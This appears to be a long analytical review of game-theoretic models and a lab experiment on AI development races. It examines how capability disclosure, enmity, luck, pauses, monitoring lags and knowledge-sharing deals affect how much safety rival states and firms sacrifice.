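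States could also lower enmity by agreeing to share the prize. The model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a pledge by each firm to give part of its winnings to good causes. A firm that loses has less to regret, which has the same effect on safety as lower enmity. If firms pledge half their winnings and consider the donation 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 works like one of 0.625, and a leader with a gap of 0.1 raises its safety from 0.1 to 0.16. Firms in the model rarely want to withdraw their support after learning each other's capabilities, and public information often makes them more willing to join. But these results assume that the winner pays, and no court could force a state that had just won a race for dominance to do so, as one might force a company.

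Adding competitors raises the risk of disaster, except when capabilities are private and very spread out. At an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% when teams know no one's capabilities, from 33% to 67% when each knows only its own, and from 42% to 67% when all capabilities are public. Each of the leading AI states contains several developers, so a government that compares only its national champion with the other side's may underestimate how close the nearest competitor is. But if firms within a state don't see each other's success as a disaster, a model of five equally hostile teams overstates the risk.

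### Adding luck

The harsh result for close rivals depends on how the model picks a winner. A laggard that cuts safety just enough to score slightly above the leader goes from certain to lose to certain to win. Because a tiny cut can win everything, each side has a reason to keep cutting. In real competitions, developers rarely know for sure who will finish first, and a developer that finishes second may still do well. If either is true, a tiny advantage is worth much less, so a developer would give up much less safety to get it.

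Emery-Xu and colleagues replace the sudden jump with a smooth curve. In their model a state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where the lead is its score minus its rival's after subtracting precautions, and exp is the exponential function. *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 88% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the higher score always wins.

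Luck changes the close race between states at 1.8 and 1.7 a great deal. If two equally strong states with enmity *e* can see each other, trimming safety by ε raises a state's chance of winning by *m*ε/4. The gain is *mes*ε/4 and the cost is ε/2, so both choose a safety level of 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1. They take full precautions at low decisiveness and almost none at high decisiveness. The calculation for unequal states is similar, and at maximum enmity it gives these results:

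| Decisiveness *m* | Safety of the state at 1.8 | Safety of the state at 1.7 | Chance that the stronger state wins | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 53% | 2% |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 55% | 66% |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 65% | 88% |
| Unlimited | 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 90% |

The risk of disaster from the same two capability levels ranges from almost none to near certainty, depending on the race. Exchanging scores that show two states to be nearly equal is therefore dangerous only if both believe that a small lead will decide the outcome.

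Emery-Xu and colleagues' main comparison sets μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. Private information is riskier than public information when decisiveness is below about 6, and less risky above that. If decisiveness is close to zero, both are perfectly safe, because nobody gives up safety for an advantage that hardly affects the result. As in the older model, a race in which competitors don't know even their own capability is always at least as safe as one with private information.

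They explain the change of order by how quickly states respond as luck starts to matter. Suppose a fully decisive race becomes slightly less so. In a close race with public information, the two scores are almost equal, so even a little luck removes much of the leader's advantage. Cutting corners no longer guarantees victory, and both states quickly become more careful. With private information, the winner is usually well ahead, so a little luck hardly changes its chances. A weak state still does not know whether its rival is also weak, so it keeps taking risks. As luck increases, laggards also win more often, which adds to the risk in both conditions because they take fewer precautions.

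At the same μ and enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which leave out luck, give a risk of 49.5% under both private and public information. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that risk under public information falls slightly as decisiveness rises beyond 20. At these settings, then, public information is worse in fairly decisive races, but the difference disappears as luck does. At an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the difference would remain, because the risks without luck are 42% under public information and 33% under private. The point at which the order changes depends on the chosen numbers, so 6 should not be read as a threshold for real races.

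Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low if developers must search a wide field of ideas for one that works, and high if the new technology improves on an existing one. In AI, today's lead is a good predictor of who will finish first if more computing power reliably produces better systems, but a much weaker one if the last steps need an idea that nobody has had yet. In their forum summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager tentatively conclude that public knowledge seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages, and they warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

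The states in the model know how decisive the race is, but real governments must guess. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype could raise the risk by convincing officials that progress is rapid and certain, so that they cut corners even if it isn't. According to their article, public knowledge helps early in a race, but private knowledge is safer near the finish. A government that followed this advice would share scores for years and then stop, and its rival might reasonably take the silence as a sign that the finish was near.

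### When the losing system can also cause a disaster

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a state that loses the race never builds its system, so its recklessness harms nobody. This assumption is doubtful for AI, because a state that came second would probably keep testing and using what it had.

Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore model overall safety as a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. The winner's weight, γ, runs from 1 (only the winner's safety counts) down to 0.5 (both count equally). As the loser's weight rises, the race becomes more dangerous whatever the states know. The researchers check the public case by simulation, at decisiveness levels of 5 and 10, and find the same pattern.

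The main reason is that a state that takes precautions now bears all of the lost speed but gets only part of the benefit. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this with carbon emissions, which countries cut too little because the benefits go to everyone. In a risky race with no information, where both states' safety counts equally and enmity is 0.9, each state's safety is 55% of what it would be if only the winner's counted.

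However, if enmity is below its maximum, a weak state has more reason to be careful, because its system could cause a disaster even if it loses. States of middling strength then become the most reckless, and they win more often than weak ones. In the simulations, the shirking on safety outweighs the extra care, and total risk rises.

This matters for the hopeful half of the argument about transparency, that states will compete less if they discover they are far apart. When capabilities are visible and luck plays no part, the laggard's safety level is 1 − *e* times the leader's, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard never chooses a safety level above 0.1, no matter how far behind it is. A laggard that finds the leader's success almost as bad as a disaster has little to lose by being reckless, even if its chance of winning is very small. Proof of a wide gap therefore calms the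 leader but barely changes the laggard's behavior. That is enough if only the winner's system is dangerous, but if both systems are, the proof removes only part of the danger.

When enmity is low, disclosing a large gap could calm both sides. At an enmity of 0.2, for example, a laggard that is far behind chooses a safety level of 0.8. The value of the same test results therefore depends on how much each government would mind the other's success.

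### When the leader can pause

In the models so far, each state chooses a point on a sliding scale of precautions. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let two states choose only between pausing, which carries no risk of disaster, and racing, which carries a 15% risk if the state wins. Their preprint is about a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field.

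They also change the payoffs. In the older models, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Here it does harm *C*, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1, and *C* can be as large as a government fears. The chance of winning follows the same curve as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, but with decisiveness replaced by its inverse, which Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. A state that races while its rival pauses gains a head start equal to the precautions it skips.

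They find four possible situations. In *Preemption*, both states race because each fears being overtaken more than it fears a disaster. In *Trust*, each state will pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. In *Safe Harmony*, both pause. In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion comes from a difference in what racing can buy. Suppose that the leader would win 88% of the time if both states did the same thing. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which is a large gain for a 15% risk if it wins. The leader is likely to win even if it pauses, so it prefers to avoid the risk of causing a disaster itself. At an uncertainty of 0.1 (a decisiveness of 10), and if the loser gets nothing, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give the following outcomes:

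| Cost of disaster *C* | The states are level | The leader would win 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race (Preemption) | Both race (Preemption) |
| 2.5 | Both pause or both race (Trust) | Leader pauses, laggard races (Subversion) |
| 5 | Both pause or both race (Trust) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
| 10 | Both pause (Safe Harmony) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |

Suppose both governments put the cost of a disaster at 2.5, believe they are level, and have agreed to pause. If they then exchange test results and learn that one is well ahead, the laggard will prefer to race and the agreement will fail. If both put the cost at 5, the same news makes the pause more secure, because the leader will pause whatever the laggard does and the laggard will follow. Evidence that two states are closer than they thought makes a mutual pause possible when the cost is 2.5, but makes a race possible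 again when it is 5.

These outcomes conflict with the older models' rule that close races are the most dangerous. Two evenly matched states can sustain a pause if they trust each other, but a state that is clearly behind may refuse a pause that the leader would accept. The older models could not produce this result, because in them a loser's worst outcome is as bad as a disaster and no state is afraid enough to stop.

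Luck makes pausing easier in this model too. When technological uncertainty doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the cost at which two evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause falls from about 1.6 to 0.8. Roussel and colleagues, citing Armstrong and colleagues, conjecture that uncertainty about the size of the capability gap would also make a moratorium more stable, but they do not model this. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that hidden capabilities are more dangerous than visible ones when decisiveness is moderate, which gives some reason to doubt the conjecture.

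The numbers in the table depend on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers about very bad outcomes. They also argue that losing control is increasingly seen as a serious harm, citing open letters, American polls and the creation of government safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not how bad a government would consider a disaster when it was about to fall behind. Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a government could also continue development with more attention to safety, an option their model leaves out.

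### What the models assume

Each state in these models moves only once, so the danger shown for close rivals is little evidence of what happens when states publish scores to check on a mutual slowdown. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that when agreements are possible, states can make their behaviour depend on each other's, and information can sometimes leave everyone better off.

Capabilities are also fixed in this model, so learning about a rival can change how careful a state is but not how strong it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that such races are too short for states to raise their military spending much. The assumption is hard to accept for AI because companies have bought more chips every year for a decade. A laggard that learns how far behind it is can ask for more money, and one that sees a new ability demonstrated knows that the ability is possible.

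In Stafford and colleagues' model, a lagging state can catch up. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a larger gap lowers the risk in that model when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. This is a second reason to doubt that proof of a wide gap would calm bitter rivals.

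Disclosure in the models is also free, exact and believed. States don't decide whether to reveal their capabilities, and they don't bluff. But a state with a capability of 1.8, a μ of 2 and an enmity of 1 would prefer private information. It then wins 90% of the time at a safety level of 0.9, for an expected payoff of 0.81. If both capabilities are public, its expected payoff falls to 0.65, because it must cut its precautions whenever its rival is close in capability. A state with a capability of 0.6 gets 0.09 either way. The strongest states, whose results matter most, have the most to lose from an honest exchange, even before they consider what a rival might learn about their methods.

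Believable but imprecise test results would probably make the race less dangerous than the public case suggests. A laggard unsure of the leader's exact capability cannot know how far to cut safety to win, so small cuts help it less, much as they do when luck affects who wins. Neither model includes this case, which is the one real evaluations would produce. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertain and fuzzy information about capabilities as a possible refinement.

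Motives also affect safety, though these models treat them as known. In one extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. If one state cares less about a disaster, both take fewer precautions. The researchers suggest that a state could also cut corners because it thinks its rival believes the race is highly decisive, even if it does not believe this itself. If a state revealed all its capability scores, its rival might still not know how bad that state thinks a disaster would be or how decisive it believes the race is.

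## Models in which rivals watch each other slow down

When both sides in a race move repeatedly, a state can hold back as long as its rival does, and speed up if it catches the rival cheating. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, argue that this gives information a benefit that one-move models leave out.

Some heads of AI companies describe their own position similarly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange.

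### Patent races and the discouraged laggard

Long before AI became a concern, economists studied rivals who watch each other in patent races, where firms spend money on research and the first to make the invention takes the whole prize. Suppose two firms each need about ten months of work, and one started a day earlier. If the work is predictable, and the leader can see and match any extra effort by the laggard, the laggard will finish a day behind however much it spends. It does better to drop out, and the leader can then work at whatever pace is cheapest.

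Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that an arbitrarily small head start can keep rivals out. The result depends on the laggard being unable to leapfrog, meaning overtake the leader in expected time to the finish. If a lucky experiment could save a month, a one-day lead matters little and both firms stay in the race. The economists Harris and Vickers developed the idea that a lead discourages rivals, known as the *discouragement effect*, later in the 1980s, using models where firms observe and respond to each other's progress.

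Secrecy weakens the effect, because a firm that cannot see the leader does not know that it should give up. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) study races in which firms keep their progress secret. They find that the waste from duplicated research is likely to come early in the race, and that stronger patent rights need not lead firms to disclose more.

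A score of 90 against 40 might discourage a lagging state, as a large gap discourages a firm in a patent race, and leave the leader time for safety work. But a firm drops out of a patent race because second place earns nothing and quitting saves money, while a state that came second in AI would still own a very capable system. Patent races also carry no risk of a disaster that hits both sides, so they don't show how reckless a laggard would become if it stayed in.

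### Stopping where the rival can see it

*Racing to Ruin* adds the risk of a shared disaster to this kind of race. Two firms advance at the same speed, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm is advancing, both face a *hazard*, the rate at which disaster arrives. At a constant hazard of 0.5, disaster arrives after two units of time on average. The hazard depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and it drops to zero once both firms have stopped. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

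A firm deciding whether to push on compares the rate at which doing so would increase its profits with the hazard. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that is level with its rival can increase its profits at a rate of 0.8 by pushing on while the rival stands still, with 0.3 coming from a more valuable product and 0.5 from a larger share of the market. The hazard starts at 0.2 and rises exponentially, reaching 0.8 after about 3.5 units of time. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the technology never goes past this point, which they call the ceiling.

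The proof works backwards from the ceiling. If one firm stops there, its rival sees this and stops too, because it would now risk more than it could gain by continuing. Each firm can therefore work out in advance that its own stop will end the race, which is better than continuing under a rising hazard while its rival also advances. The result extends to more than two firms, because each one knows that those still racing will see it stop.

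The firms can see each other but still do not reach the outcome they would both like best. The 0.5 that comes from market share is one firm's gain and the other's loss, so if they could commit to stopping together, they would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, after about 1.0 unit of time. In equilibrium, the leading firm stops between 1.9 and 3.5. The lower figure is where a firm would stop if its rival had never moved from the start.

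Another of the paper's examples adds a detection lag of random length. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25, the discount rate is 0.1, and the hazard is always 1. Both firms would be best off stopping immediately, since stopping together is worth 10 times current profits and racing until disaster is worth 1.18 times.

Endless racing is still an equilibrium if the average detection lag is more than 15 units of time. A firm that stopped alone would lose ground to its rival while the danger continued. With a lag of 15, the rival has only about a 6% chance of noticing the stop before a disaster, so stopping first is worth no more than racing.

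A lag of 15 is very long here, because the disaster arrives after one unit of time on average. If each firm is certain that the other would respond to a stop, even poor monitoring rules out endless racing in this example. With a shorter lag, the remaining problem is that each firm would rather stop second. A firm that holds out gains only what it can earn before it learns that its rival has stopped, so it has little reason to hold out long when the lag is short. The firms overshoot the ceiling by an amount that shrinks roughly in line with the lag.

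### How much the rivals must trust each other

The results change more when firms are unsure whether their rivals will ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh model this by supposing that each firm might be a "crazy" type that never does. Such a type need not be irrational, since a government that did not believe in the danger would behave the same way.

Two firms that are both willing to stop can do so in two ways. One can stop first and hope that its rival is also willing and notices in time. Or they can both stop on an agreed date, although each is then tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival responds sooner. But it also makes an agreed date harder to keep, because confirmation takes less time and each firm therefore loses less by waiting for it.

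With the numbers from the last example, the paper's formulas give the lowest chance of a willing rival at which each way of stopping works:

| Average detection lag | Stopping on an agreed date | Stopping first |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 7% | 26% |
| 2 | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 12% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 8% |

At a lag of 2, for example, the outcome depends on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is willing to stop. If trust is below 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between 9% and 17%, two willing firms can either stop on an agreed date or race forever in equilibrium, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 17%, stopping first is worth the risk, and the chance that two willing firms race forever falls quickly as trust grows.

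Faster monitoring can therefore end restraint before making it possible again. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is willing to stop. With a monitoring lag of 3.3, an agreed stopping date can hold. Once the lag falls below about 2.3, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so the agreed date fails, and neither trusts the other enough to stop first. Restraint becomes possible again only when the lag falls below about 0.56. Two governments could lose a working agreement by improving their monitoring of each other from poor to fair.

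In the example, this reversal occurs only at trust levels between about 7% and 12%. Those levels are so low because disaster is near and stopping together is worth over eight times as much as racing, so stopping first can be worthwhile even if the rival probably won't follow. If the hazard were 0.6 and the discount rate 0.3, stopping first would require a 27% chance of a willing rival even with instant detection, compared with 5% in the example.

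The restraint that returns is also fragile. At 8.3% trust, two willing firms may still race forever up to about 30% of the time even with instant detection, so better monitoring cannot fully replace trust.

Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling applies only if firms that stop cannot resume. If they can, threats to restart could push the race past the ceiling or support an earlier stop than the model with permanent stopping allows. A government could restart an idle data centre quickly, so a permanent stop is more like dismantling the data centre than announcing a pause.

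They also consider dangers that remain after everyone has stopped, such as the risk that a system already in use could fail at any time. In that case, only the growth of the danger restrains firms, not its level. Firms that already face a severe but steady risk have little future profit to protect, so they race for longer.

### Slowing to the speed of safety work

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, each firm can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race) and change it at any time. Safety work raises a safety threshold at a constant speed *g*, which neither firm controls. Both firms face a hazard whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold. Firms that are pacing keep their capabilities at the threshold and advance together at speed *g*.

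Suppose, for example, that safety work advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5). A firm's progress at full speed raises its own profits at a rate α = 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate β = 1. The discount rate is *r* = 3, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. If both firms pace forever, each gets 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.4 per unit of current profit. If both race from the threshold, each gets 1/(*r* − α + β + λ) = 1/(2 + λ).

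When the hazard is below 0.5, racing is worth more than 0.4. A firm can always secure that payoff by racing, because its rival cannot go faster than full speed, so no agreement to pace lasts. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both firms would prefer to pace, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that always races, so pacing and racing are both equilibria. Above 1, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm slightly ahead does better to slow to the safe speed for a while, even against a rival that never slows, because only the leading firm's capability creates the danger.

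Faster safety work makes restraint more likely, because firms that pace can then grow faster. If *g* were 0.8, the boundaries between the three regions would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.45 would then rule out the permanent race, whereas it rules out pacing when safety work moves at half speed.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits at the safety threshold while the laggard races to catch up, and then both move at the safe speed. The leader gives up its whole lead, so whether it waits depends on what it expects the laggard to do once it catches up. In one simulated case, a leader that waited for a rival that never stopped racing earned 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start.

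Restraint also has to begin early. If two equally advanced firms are already above the threshold, they must pause until safety work catches up, losing growth and remaining in danger while they wait. In the worked example with a hazard of 0.7, they prefer to race if the wait would exceed about 0.07 units of time. Rivals who compare results and find themselves both far past the threshold may therefore have less reason to slow down than rivals who compare early.

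### The longest lag that sustains pacing

Firms in this model see each other's capabilities immediately, so a firm that speeds up provokes its rival right away. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each system stays hidden for a fixed time *L* before its developer deploys it, and that it earns nothing and poses no danger until then. A firm that secretly switches from half speed to full speed builds a lead of half of *L* before its rival sees anything. The rival then races too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are at full speed.

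In the example, the cheater's payoff is (1 − *x*)/(1.5 + λ) + *x*/(2 + λ), where *x* = exp(−(1.5 + λ)*L*). The first term is what it earns while its rival is still pacing, and the second is what it earns afterwards. With no lag, this is the racing payoff. At a hazard of 0.7, the cheater's payoff rises from 0.37 with no lag to 0.45 if the rival never finds out. It reaches 0.4, the value of pacing, at a lag of about 0.20, which is *L*\*, the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained.

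| Hazard above the threshold | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Any |

The time unit is arbitrary. If it is one year, the two values of *L*\* are about ten weeks and seven months, but the discount rate then implies that firms value a dollar of profit a year from now at five cents. If the unit is ten years, they value that dollar at 74 cents, and the lags are about two and six years. The more useful result is that raising the hazard from 0.7 to 0.9 triples the tolerable lag.

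Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by letting an organisation such as METR track their research from inside. In the equilibrium that sustains pacing, a firm needs to know only whether its rival has kept to the safe speed. An evaluator could report this without publishing scores or revealing who is ahead.

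A shorter lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. When development is hidden, both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag and every level of risk. This is partly because Fudenberg and Koh use a looser definition of equilibrium here, which does not require that firms would carry out threats they never have to act on.

### From firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh model firms, and only suggest in footnotes that the model could extend to the United States and China. In the model, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster. They point out that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also took the harm to society into account, and a government has more reason than a company to do so.

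Hostility between states can make restraint easier to sustain if a rival's progress does more harm while the gain from one's own progress stays the same, because an endless race is then worse for both sides. In the one-move models, by contrast, greater enmity always makes a risky race worse. In the worked example, at a hazard of 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lengthens *L*\* from 0.20 to 0.31. But a government that hates its rival probably also puts a higher value on getting ahead. Raising α from 2 to 2.3, with β at 1, shortens *L*\* to about 0.04, so a small increase in the value of getting ahead can cancel the effect of a large increase in the harm from a rival's progress.

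The model also assumes that both sides know where the safety threshold is. Two governments could accept each other's test results and still disagree about which score is dangerous. The one with the lower threshold would then think the other was cheating.

### When a visible laggard gambles

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose only how fast to go or when to stop. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, states repeatedly choose whether to deploy their technology or wait until it is safer. Each state sees the other's level of knowledge, which grows by chance, and a state that reaches the highest level can deploy safely.

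A simple example shows why a laggard might not wait. Suppose a state's payoff is 0 for winning, −*e* for losing and −1 for a disaster, where *e* is enmity. The laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of failing and then losing. Its expected payoff is −*e* if it waits and −0.2 − 0.5*e* if it deploys, so it deploys if *e* is above 0.4. If its chance of winning were only 5%, with the same risk of disaster, it would deploy only if *e* were above 0.8.

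A laggard is dangerous when it hates its rival and is close enough to have a real chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare competing states to runners. Those far behind give up, and those level with the leader can hope to win fairly, but a runner who is a little behind can win only by cutting a corner.

In this model, the risk falls when a dangerous laggard catches up, because it can now get the same performance more safely. In the one-move race models, two hostile rivals become more dangerous as they draw level. The results differ because a state in this model can wait for a safe version and still win. That assumption is reasonable if a few months of extra testing would not decide the race, but it fits poorly if either side might win next week.

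A leader that sees a desperate laggard may also become more reckless and deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues see similar risks if better spying ends secrecy between great powers. Openness would make hostile rivals more cautious if it closed the gap between them, but it would also give weak laggards enough knowledge to start taking dangerous risks.

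Exchanging safety methods can backfire too. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version available if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, both hold back while one is behind, and the overall risk is lower. A method that cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Where there are several equilibria, the paper reports the least dangerous one, so these results describe the best case.

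### Trading knowledge for restraint

In the 2022 draft by Stafford and Trager, a leading state and a laggard both do research that brings everyday benefits, occasional accidents that hurt both, and some chance of a breakthrough to "transformative AI", which gives whoever reaches it a lasting advantage. The leader can offer a deal in which the laggard stops its research and receives an older discovery each time the leader makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

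The leader's promise is believable because the gap stays constant. If the leader paid the laggard money instead of sharing knowledge, the gap would grow, the laggard's threat to resume racing would weaken, and the leader would eventually stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the money at the start. In the model, payments work under some conditions, but sharing knowledge can work where payments fail.

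The deal often requires the gap between the leader and the laggard to be the right size. Stafford and Trager measure the gap in discoveries, and give an example in which only a gap of two works. If the gap is one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If the gap is three or more, the leader is too confident of winning to give anything away. Higher stakes can make a deal possible. When Stafford and Trager lower the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1, no gap works, because the leader has less to fear from a race.

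This window exists when everyday AI advances are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep racing, but not so valuable that no gap produces a deal. If their value is below this range, a large enough gap always prevents a race, because the laggard gives up or accepts a deal.

Accurate test results could therefore help or hurt a negotiation. If the scores were 70 and 64, the trailing state might think the race was too close for it to settle. If they were 90 and 40, the leader might see no need to offer the other anything. With scores between these extremes, both states might decide that a bargain was worth having. However, nobody can convert test scores into the number of discoveries used in the model.

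Stafford and Trager draw a historical parallel with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly approved in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained a right to share in civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union added the sharing provisions after other governments objected to their draft. According to a 1958 American intelligence estimate, some of those governments could have built a weapon within ten years.

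The parallel supports the idea that leaders make concessions to laggards who are close enough to worry them, but it is weaker evidence that such a trade prevents a race. One historian whom Stafford and Trager cite denies that the United States saw the treaty as a trade, and states became more likely to pursue weapons after receiving civilian nuclear help, according to some of the research they review. A leader in AI would face the same problem, since knowledge it shared for civilian use could help the laggard if the deal collapsed.

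The deal can work without perfect monitoring. In one version of the model, the laggard can cheat by doing research in secret, but in some cases it gains nothing by doing so, for instance if the breakthrough is a long way off or accidents are likely and damaging. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands them over one at a time on a fixed schedule. After a run of bad luck, the leader may have nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating. The deal then collapses even though nobody broke it, unless an evaluator both sides trust can confirm that the leader has found nothing new.

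## Laboratory experiments and simulations

Race models assume that a player who learns where its rival stands works out and plays the best response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers in a small technology race to see what people actually do.

### People in a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 finished the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. Each person played a company competing with one anonymous rival. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe 1.5 steps. When the race ended, the player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the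 prize.

Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. A winning or tied player risked a setback that wiped out all its points from the race. The probability of this setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the player's group.

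The race lasts nine rounds on average. If both players choose Safe in all nine, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, it finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points. A tiny cut in safety can also win the race in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

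If both players choose Unsafe throughout, each can expect about 61 points when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60%, and 7 when it is 90%. In the lowest-risk group, an all-out race is therefore slightly better for both players than mutual caution. Only the other two groups faced the problem that worries race modellers, in which both players may race even though mutual caution would leave both better off.

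Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main expectations, that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a separate gambling task would predict who chose Unsafe. The data supported neither. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

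Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after people did not behave as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that account for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. About 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group, so the groups differed in nationality as well as in the risk they faced.

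### Copying a rival and falling behind

The findings about rivals and race position come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their registered predictions had failed. Such analyses are useful for suggesting ideas, but they are weaker evidence than predictions made in advance, because trying many comparisons will turn up some striking patterns by chance.

The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and their clearest pattern is that people tended to copy their rivals. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was at an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.83 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). An increase of this size would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The *p*-value is the probability of finding a pattern at least this strong if there were no real one.

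Players whose rivals chose Safe were more likely to choose Safe themselves, so copying can spread restraint as well as recklessness. They were reacting to their rivals' safety effort, which a capability score does not show.

The evidence about race position is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by 26% (a coefficient of −0.296, *p* = 0.048). In a version of the regression that leaves out the player's first choice in the race, the estimated cut is 21% and is no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.113). After other rounds, the effect of a lead shrinks or reverses, as adding up the coefficients shows:

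| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

People chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, so both players can have chosen Safe in at most about 42% of rounds. When the regression does not separate these four situations, leaders are slightly more likely than laggards to choose Unsafe, but the difference is not significant. The evidence therefore does not fully support the claim that falling behind drives unsafe development.

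The preregistered analysis gives weaker results for rivals too. It gives each pair its own baseline level of recklessness, so it mostly compares different rounds played by the same pair. In this analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice raises the odds of an Unsafe reply by about a third (*p* = 0.057), and each step of lead lowers them by about a quarter (*p* = 0.064). Both *p*-values are slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some of the copying in the main regressions may therefore reflect a difference between pairs that settled into racing and pairs that settled into caution, although copying in the early rounds could have created that difference.

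Players in this game start level, and the only way to get ahead is to choose Unsafe more often than the rival. Habitually reckless players will therefore tend to be in the lead and to keep choosing Unsafe, which may be why the effect reverses in the lower half of the table. A state can also lead in AI because it has more chips or better researchers, and the experiment can't show how people react to a gap that comes from something other than carelessness.

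Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment did not vary what players could see. After each round, players saw both sides' choices, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that better transparency, among other measures, could reduce the pressure to match a rival's unsafe behaviour. But their players already had almost complete transparency, and they chose Unsafe most of the time. Because no group played without this information, the experiment cannot show whether seeing the rival made players more or less reckless.

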